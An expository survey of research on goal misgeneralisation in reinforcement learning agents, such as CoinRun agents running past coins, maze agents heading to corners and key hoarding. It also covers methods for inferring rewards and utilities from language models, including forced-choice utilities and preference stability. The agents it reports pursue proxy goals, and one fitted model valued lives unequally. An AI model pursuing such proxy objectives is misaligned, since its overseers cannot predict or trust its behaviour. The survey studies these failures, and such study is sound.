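CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to play a version where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. It practised on 100,000 randomly generated levels, which varied too much for it to succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places and changed nothing else.

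The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new condition but pursues something other than its training reward. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward was correctly specified, since the coin was worth 10 points in every level. But reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level earned the same points throughout training. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ties that Amin and Singh found in IRL.

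The coin did have some influence on the agent. The researchers worked out how often a player who couldn't see the coin would bump into it by chance. Even the agent that had only ever found the coin at the right end missed it less often in the test than such a player would.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test, and doing so in more levels increased the likelihood further. In the levels with a randomly placed coin, an agent that ran past it to the end earned nothing.

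### Mazes, keys and chests

In another experiment, an agent controlling a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a larger region around the corner, up to 16 cells across. These agents found cheese elsewhere more often, but they still relied on its usual location unless the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers because going to the corner no longer earned the full reward in training.

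Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals.

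In the keys-and-chests task, an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

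*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to get a key. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on a learned reward function that gave points for reaching the top of the ladder. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Unlike the agent that hoarded keys, it was pursuing exactly the reward it had trained on. An observer who saw only the behaviour couldn't tell whether the reward function or the training had gone wrong.

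### "Move right" or "move to the wall"

Running to the end of a CoinRun level is consistent with more than one goal, such as moving right or reaching the wall that had always stood beside the coin. To distinguish between these two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent's network has an "actor" output, which chooses the moves, and a "critic" output, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but the critic doesn't affect the moves once training is over. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels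 with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept running.

The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, which complicates the search for an internal objective. An investigator who relied on the critic, an obvious place to look because it assigns values to situations, would wrongly predict that the agent stops at the wall.

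A small change in wording can hide this difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarizes the experiment as one in which the agent ignored the coin and "navigated to its original location instead". That is a fair description when the wall is solid, but when the agent can pass through the wall, it runs past the coin's original location.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of ability

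Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation formally using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the test and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. If the behaviour is more probable under the device hypothesis, the policy has failed in some other way.

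For a policy that passes this test, Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible behavioural objective R:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) P(R),

where τ is the recorded behaviour in the test environment and P(R) is the probability that the investigator gave to R beforehand. Suppose an investigator considers "coin", "right" and "wall" equally likely. The agent runs past a coin to the end of a level, which has probability 0.02 if it wants the coin and 0.6 under either of the other goals. The investigator now gives "right" and "wall" about 49% each. In a level with a permeable wall, the agent runs through it. If this has probability 0.6 under "right", 0.05 under "wall" and 0.02 under "coin", the probability of "right" rises to 92%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

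The probabilities add up to 100% even if the policy has no goal, so using the formula assumes there is one, as ordinary IRL does. The comparison with devices tests that assumption before anyone attributes an objective to the policy.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a grid of 20 by 20 cells. They didn't train any agents for this, but wrote rules that generated four kinds of path. The scores are negative logarithms, as in Orseau and colleagues' own grid, so lower is better:

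| Path | Agents | Devices | Probability of an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly classifies the path to the old location as goal-directed and the random wandering as a lack of ability. But these are ideal cases, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible prior probabilities for the goals are hard to choose. For CoinRun, they judged by watching the agent play instead of doing the calculation.

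The result for CoinRun could depend on which devices one allows. A rule such as "keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way" resembles the simple devices in the grid, and it might explain much of the CoinRun agent's behaviour without reference to a goal. If it explained the behaviour better than a goal does, the agent's failure wouldn't count as goal misgeneralisation under the definition. The mouse's behaviour is harder to explain with such a rule, because the route to the upper right corner of a maze often leads left or down.

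Other researchers have not always distinguished between the two kinds of failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of a policy in the form of a decision tree, a set of if-then tests that a person can read. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. Reading the tree revealed that the policy had solved this layout without learning the general task, and a test with the goal and lava in new places confirmed it. The case study calls this goal misgeneralisation, but the agent got stuck in the new layouts, which Langosco and colleagues would count as a failure of capability. The example still shows how inspecting a policy can reveal a problem before the policy is tested in new conditions.

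### Two goals in one network

Reading a neural network is much harder. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, which has 3.5 million parameters. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region.

Mini and colleagues ran the network in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In each maze, the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split, so the agent had to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. In many of the others it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither.

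Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from the maze's layout whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always predicting "yes" is right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time on mazes not used to fit it. The model used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision point to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The researchers conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

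An agent with a single reward function that gave value to both the cheese and the corner, and discounted later rewards, would tend to go for whichever was fewer steps away, since it can't walk through walls. But Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese still helped to predict the agent's choice after they accounted for the number of steps. Cheese that looks close seems to attract the agent even when the route is long, which a reward for cheese and corners would not explain.

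The researchers also looked for the goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They inspected the channels and found eleven that were active where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they replaced the numbers in them with numbers from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese.

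Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network often sent the agent to a place without any cheese. This worked better for places near the route to the top right corner than for places far from it. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

In a further test, Mini and colleagues measured how the cheese changed the network's activity and subtracted that change, which made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the top right corner made it more likely to go there, and doing both at once produced both effects. This suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate in the network. However, adding the cheese pattern didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern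 didn't make it avoid the corner.

These experiments give better evidence of how the agent produces its behaviour than watching the agent does. They also show why a researcher who finds a representation of the cheese should be careful about concluding that the agent wants cheese, since an agent with the same network often goes to the corner instead.

### Which proxy training will produce

Langosco and colleagues name two requirements for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, or the agent will simply fail in new levels. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but diverges from it later. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler to detect than the intended goal, or that provide reward more often, as keys do compared with chests. These expectations are not enough to predict which of several proxies an agent will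 learn.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's behaviour in new conditions from its training history. Their agents learned to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

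Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between two objects, because each training maze contained only one. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score and assuming that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

This is the Boltzmann model again. Under this model, an agent that prefers A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1 must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence that one ranking describes most of an agent's choices, although predicting the more frequent choice is easier than predicting the exact odds.

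The rankings depended on more than the latest goal. Agents that had trained on two objects still valued features of the earlier one, even features the later one lacked. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which Brown and Young attribute to a known bias of convolutional networks, the type they used. But the type of network can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks and their agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

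To predict the rankings, Brown and Young represent an agent's values by ten numbers, one per feature, and simulate how training changes them. In the simplest case, where all values start at zero and the agent trains on one object φ, the value of another object φ′ becomes

V(φ′) = V(φ) × (φ′·SSᵀφ) / (φ·SSᵀφ).

Here φ and φ′ list the features of the two objects as ones and zeros, and the matrix S describes how strongly the network learns from each feature. Suppose it learns twice as strongly from shape as from colour. If training gives a red cross a value of 1, a blue cross gets 4/5 and a red ring 1/5.

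Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. Parameters fitted only to agents with one training goal also predicted the choices of agents with two. The method has so far worked on one type of network in one type of maze, with one run per training history. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so the method may not yet explain much about the effects of order.

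When two rewards tie in IRL, experience of this kind with similar agents can make one of them more likely.

An agent's behaviour also depends on when training stops. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a simulated mouse in an open grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it reliably went to the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. After that, it learned to go straight to the cheese.

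Their explanation is that training trades performance against simplicity. They prove that an idealised Bayesian learner, after n episodes, favours the policy with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n,

where G is the policy's regret, meaning how far its return falls short of the best possible, and λ measures its complexity. Suppose that going to the cheese has a λ 20 higher than going to the corner, and a regret 0.1 lower. The learner then switches to the cheese after about 1,460 episodes. If cheese outside the corner is so rare in training that the difference in regret is only 0.01, the switch takes about 19,800 episodes. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, and Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relation between the two is unknown. In their experiments, though, the estimated complexity did jump whenever the mouse moved on to a better policy.

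### Training that exposes the proxy

If no training level distinguishes the coin from the right end, a correct reward can't rule out the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version of this. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment but conflict strongly in some other environment. If training may produce any capable agent that is optimal in the training environments, it can produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal in the other environment. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is.

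Including a few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best average return. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best may therefore produce this mouse, which will fail in new mazes where the cheese is always away from the corner.

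Their experiments supported this. In their version of the cheese-in-the-corner maze and in a keys-and-chests task, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals called for different behaviour in about 10% of the training levels. In a task where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every task.

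Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so selecting for high regret picks those mazes more often. They prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within a small amount ε of the lowest possible, the policy will be within ε of optimal for any mixture of the same levels. In experiments, methods of this kind kept the agent from learning the wrong goal in the cheese-in-the-corner maze when only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished the goals. The strongest method, which could edit levels and calculate regret exactly, worked in all three tasks even when only 1 in 100,000 levels did.

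But exact regret is rarely available. When the same method had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past results, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training did. The agent seldom got a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated its regret there. The approach also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels and some way of finding or creating them. It can make an agent's goal more reliable over a known range of levels, but the theorem doesn't cover levels outside that range.

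### Reading CoinRun both ways

Suppose an investigator had watched the CoinRun agent only in its training levels and said that it wanted the coin. On the guarantee reading, that claim was false even before the coin was moved and the error came to light, because the agent was never disposed to go to the coin wherever it was.

An investigator who holds this reading should test a disposition before ascribing it to the agent, and should also test any disposition proposed in its place. The claim that the agent "wants to go right" also covers untested conditions. The permeable wall was one test of this claim. Another would be to start the agent in the middle of a level and place something it had found useful in training to its left.

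On the presupposition reading, the investigator correctly found that a reward for getting the coin fitted the training levels, but had no grounds for preferring it to a reward for reaching the right end. The investigator had also assumed that the agent pursued a single reward. The next step is to list the rewards that fit the training levels equally well and build new levels where they predict different behaviour. The investigator should then check whether any single reward predicts what the agent does in all the new levels, and does so better than a rule without a goal.

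The main CoinRun result fits the guarantee reading. Few people would say that an agent that runs past the coin in level after level had wanted the coin during training, even though they could say so by ascribing a reward function that changes when the coin moves. Brown and Young's rankings also fit this reading. One set of scores predicted most choices between objects that an agent had never seen together, so an investigator could ascribe those scores as a claim about new pairs and mostly be right.

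The presupposition reading fits the actor and the critic better, because asking what "the agent" wants assumes that its parts agree. It also better fits the network that Mini and colleagues studied. If wanting something means being disposed to go to it wherever it is, the network wants neither the cheese nor the corner. Yet it went to the cheese in most mazes, and parts of the network guided it there.

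The eleven channels appear to track the cheese in different parts of the maze, so the agent's failure to go to distant cheese probably isn't just a failure to detect it. This makes it harder to defend the guarantee reading by suggesting that distance masks a desire for cheese. The claim could be narrowed to "it goes to the cheese when the cheese is close", which is a reasonable description. But Mini and colleagues needed thousands of test mazes to find out that closeness mattered, and even with all three distances their predictions were wrong in more than one maze in six.

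## Rewards and utilities inferred from language models

Researchers learned when the maze agent heads for the cheese by moving the cheese in thousands of mazes. They can study a language model in a similar way by changing the prompt.

A language model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. In a Markov decision process, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written, an action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The researcher therefore knows the dynamics exactly. If the model's weights are public, she can also compute the policy directly, which she would have to estimate for most other agents.

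A language model's behaviour doesn't identify a single reward, since the logarithm of the model's probabilities, used as a reward, fits that behaviour perfectly. Long texts also rarely repeat, so a reward that lists a separate value for each text would be useless for a new prompt. Researchers therefore either fit a reward that depends on features of the text, or ask the model to choose between options, such as two outcomes each described in a sentence.

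### The reward behind a fine-tuned model

Developers often adjust a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reward from the tuned model's outputs.

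They used two small models called Pythia, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained a reward model to penalise toxic text and tuned both language models on it, so they knew which reward IRL should find. Their method compares pairs of outputs for the same prompt, a non-toxic one from the tuned model and a toxic one from the model before tuning. It looks for a reward of the form

R(o) = w·h(o) + b,

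where h(o) is a list of numbers that the original network computes from the output o. The method adjusts only w and b, so that the tuned model's output gets the higher reward in each pair.

Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered rewards on 500 other sentences, half of them toxic. The smaller model's recovered reward classified 84.15% of them correctly, and the larger model's 88.52%. These figures measure agreement with the sentences' labels, not how well the reward predicts what the tuned model will write.

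The choice of pairs may explain part of this success. If every preferred output is non-toxic and every rejected one is toxic, a reward that separates them will reflect toxicity, whatever the tuning rewarded. The larger model's results give some reason to suspect this. On one set of prompts, tuning lowered its probability of toxic output only from 23.65% to 22.16%, yet its recovered reward was more accurate than the smaller model's. The tuned model's outputs did matter, though, since accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50% when the tuning had gone badly.

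Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to tune new models. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.38% to 6.15% with the recovered reward, and to 6.71% with the original. The recovered reward can therefore stand in for the original in training, but this doesn't show that it predicts how the observed model would behave in new conditions.

The method produced a new version of the reward after each of 60 rounds. Eight versions for the smaller model did about equally well, but some heavily penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. The versions differ in this way because the model's outputs don't determine which one is right. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength, because it may reflect the variety of human preferences. But all eight versions came from one model tuned on one reward, so their differences can't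 be evidence of differences between people.

### Utilities from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes from a set of 500 short descriptions they had written, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt listed two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told the model to answer with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually sampled ten answers. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, their program mainly selected pairs whose ranking was still uncertain.

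They assume that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so only 69% of the time. This behaviour model resembles the Boltzmann model, with a different shape of noise.

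The choices were highly consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle like the car buyer's, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose at random for each pair. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, and the predictions were better for larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that in larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results. They then used 20 small Markov processes, each with two starting states and two end states, to test whether a reward on the end states alone could account for how the model valued the starting states. This is IRL on a very small scale. The fit improved with model size, but it was poor when they made the transition probabilities unrealistic, for example by making hard work lower the chance of a promotion. This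 is evidence that the larger models value some states as means to others.

Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

### Weighing honesty against kindness

A forced choice between two outcomes doesn't reveal why the model prefers one. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from an account of the competing goals people have when they speak. In one example of its task, somebody who has baked a cake asks a speaker for an opinion. The prompt gives the speaker's real opinion as one to five stars, and the language model chooses one of eight replies, such as "not amazing".

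The researchers took their behaviour model from earlier work on human politeness. It gives the probability of reply u when the real opinion is s as

P(u | s) ∝ exp(αU), with U = ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre.

U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the right number of stars. U_soc is the number of stars the listener would expect, and U_pre measures how well the reply conveys φ, the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The fitted quantities are the three weights, φ, and α, which has the same role as β in the Boltzmann model.

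Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" guesses one star with probability 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. One who hears "not amazing" guesses one star with probability 0.3 and expects 2.4. Leaving out U_pre, a speaker who gives honesty and kindness equal weights of 0.5 gets 0.49 from "terrible" and 0.60 from "not amazing", and so tends to be tactful. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the scores are 0.06 and −0.48, and the speaker tends to be blunt. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

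Murthy and colleagues fitted this model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with three amounts of reasoning before the answer. They told the systems to be informative, to make the listener feel good, both, or neither, and wrote the scenes in the first, second and third person. The fitted model's average squared error on held-out data was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. This is a weak test, because random parameters are much easier to outperform than a different theory of the replies would be.

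By default, systems that reasoned before answering projected more concern for honesty than those that didn't. Instructions shifted the models' weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same instructions had shifted people's. We could say that the prompt changes the model's reward, or that the model has always pursued whatever balance its prompt specifies. As with Anna's change of job, which description is right depends on whether the reward function may take the instruction as an input. Either way, weights fitted under one instruction don't describe the system under another.

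Murthy and colleagues also followed eight training runs of two open models, Qwen2.5-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Instruct, with different feedback data and training algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to influence the final weights more than the feedback data did. So someone who knew exactly what a developer had rewarded might still predict the result badly without knowing which model the developer started from.

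### Consistency, prediction and action

Consistent choices don't guarantee that a fitted utility predicts anything beyond choices of the same kind. Suppose a model always chose the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically. Its choices would contain no cycles and wouldn't depend on the order in which the two options were presented. A utility fitted to enough of the pairs would predict nearly all the others, but it wouldn't help predict what the model does when it isn't given two descriptions to compare. Mazeika and colleagues' results on lotteries make such a rule unlikely in the largest models, but their consistency results alone don't exclude it.

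*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities predict choices well within one kind of task, although its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". It fits utilities to pairwise choices that seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, made about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

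Mazeika and colleagues also tested prediction on a different kind of task by asking open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is probably far better than chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the prediction is still wrong for up to 40% of answers. The answers are also only text about a hypothetical choice.

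The four studies therefore support different claims:

| Study | Consistent choices | Held-out choices of the same kind | Action in a different kind of task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested; the reward classifies labelled sentences | Not tested; the reward can train a new model |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Yes, in large models | Yes, better in larger models | Partly, for open questions |
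| Murthy and colleagues | Not tested separately | Yes, better than random parameters | Not tested |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Yes | Yes, 94.4% on average | Refers to a gap |

### Wording, order and the option to abstain

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether language models express the same preferences after changes that should make no difference. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often changed the average response by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

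They also asked the models to judge cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values, such as individualism or collectivism. Preferences changed when the models were told to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager, and often changed a good deal when the models had to give reasons before rating the letters. Asking for reasons strongly affected preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks, but had no significant effect on preferences about power and hierarchy.

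Mazeika and colleagues had reported the opposite a month earlier. They translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors, replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, and put the questions after long extracts of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these changes.

The two results can be reconciled. Suppose five outcomes have utilities of −3, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3, and new wording reverses the order of the middle three. The correlation between the old and new utilities is still 0.998, because the extremes dominate it. A model can reliably choose a kayak over an asteroid impact while its choices between options with similar utilities depend on the wording. Khan and colleagues mostly studied such options, where a small effect is enough to change the answer.

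Large models sometimes show an order effect, choosing "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when forced to choose, and that averaging over both orders correctly turns such answers into a 50–50 split. Their evidence is that utilities predict held-out choices better after averaging. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the model had a weak preference hidden by a bias towards "A", so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

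Khan and colleagues tested indifference more directly by having GPT-4o compare lives in the 11 countries from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange-rate calculation. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o's answers favoured some countries over others, as before. When the researchers added "No preference" to the scale, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

They conclude that such rankings largely result from how the question is asked. GPT-4o may also have learned in training that "No preference" is the acceptable answer to a question about whose life matters more. Mazeika and colleagues remark that a model may deny favouring one country when asked outright, although its choices imply that it does. Both explanations fit the answers, but for predicting behaviour, which one is right matters less than which options the new condition offers. The forced ranking may help predict what a system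 does when it must send its only ambulance to one of two patients, but it is a poor guide when the system can decline to choose.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the measured agreement between a model's stated and revealed preferences depends on whether the model can abstain. Researchers often ask a model about its values in the abstract, then have it choose in concrete scenarios, and measure how well the two rankings agree. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions substantially raised agreement, because it removed comparisons where the model had no clear view. Allowing them in the scenarios as well lowered agreement to near zero or below, because many models then often answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference". A low correlation may therefore mean that a model's choices conflict with its stated values, or only that the model rarely chose either option.

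A model's preferences can also depend on where it is deployed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's ranking of countries shifts between deployment contexts. It then fits utilities for 50 outcomes separately in each context, setting the utility of one of them, "no change", to zero throughout. This can mislead, as can the anchors that economists use. If a new context makes the model like "no change" less and alters nothing else, the utilities of the other 49 outcomes will all appear to rise.

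According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Seror (2024) found that language models can behave as if guided by an underlying utility function with approximately stable moral preferences. Khan and colleagues accept that stability may hold in narrow cases and say that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. The disagreement about stability is therefore mostly about how far a result extends beyond the questions that produced it.

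### From answers to behaviour

Economists usually contrast what people say they prefer with what they choose when the choice has consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) adapts this contrast to language models. It treats the principles a model states in response to general prompts as its stated preferences, and its decisions in detailed scenarios as its revealed preferences. But a decision in a scenario is usually still text about an imaginary case. Mazeika and colleagues describe the forced choices they give models as mainly measuring stated preferences.

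*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with their choices in everyday scenarios. Questionnaire results correlated at 0.85 or more between models, and scenario choices correlated almost perfectly, while correlations among 47 human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The study also concludes that understanding a value doesn't straightforwardly lead to acting on it. This is compatible with the high correlations, because models can agree with each other on both tasks even if each model's answers on one task poorly predict its answers on the other.

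Games with other players are a harder test because a good decision depends on several objectives and on what the others will do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences separately from simple one-off decisions and from games. One fitted weight was high for every model in the simple decisions and much lower in the games, while the weight on inequality between players was close to zero in both. The study concludes that preferences estimated from simple tasks do not directly apply to strategic ones.

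The lower weight does not necessarily mean that the models had different preferences in the games. A model that misjudges what the other player will do can make choices that don't serve its own preferences, and a researcher who overlooks the error will infer the wrong weight. So the preferences may not have persisted in the games, or they may have persisted without manifesting in the models' choices. The prediction failed either way, so someone who wants to know how a model will negotiate should estimate its preferences from negotiations.

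On the guarantee reading, these results make it risky to say that GPT-4o values lives in one country more than lives in another, because forced choices between descriptions give little evidence of how it would make real decisions. The inferred utility can still be a good summary of the forced choices, though, on the presupposition reading.

### An agent in a grid, from outside and inside

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, acting as an agent in a simple grid world. The prompt contained a complete map of the grid, with one token for each cell, and the model chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open floors to mazes without loops. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each.

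On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves lay on a shortest route to the goal, and on the largest, 78.7% did. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as it would have if the agent had relied on a habit such as heading for the top right corner.

Keys distracted the agent even when it didn't need them. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's training led it to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained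 also collected useless keys, but those agents had earned rewards by using keys in the same game.

To find out how the agent represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small network that predicts the contents of each cell from the language model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probe was right for about 70% of cells, and it placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average. A simpler, linear probe was right for only about 39% of cells.

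With this decoded map, Arghal and colleagues could ask whether a wrong move would have been right if the map were accurate:

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the wrong moves made sense on the decoded map. The researchers attribute many of the agent's failures to an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Internal evidence can help separate these explanations, because an agent that misjudges where the goal is behaves much like one that isn't pursuing it.

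The calculation assumes that the agent wants to reach the goal square, and tests only whether it had the wrong map. It also assumes that the agent acts on the map that the probe decodes, which the table gives some reason to doubt. If the agent followed the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the real grid, but on average they fit it worse. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to information lost when they reduce a blurred location to a single cell. When they allowed several possible locations, the moves did fit the decoded map better than the real grid, but this method also lets more moves count as optimal. Chance may also contribute, since an open grid often has two equally good moves, which makes it easier for a wrong move to look right on a slightly inaccurate map.

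An intervention would be better evidence that the agent uses the map. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move. Replacing it in a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect. Mini and colleagues had more success with the maze network, where changing eleven channels was often enough to redirect the agent.

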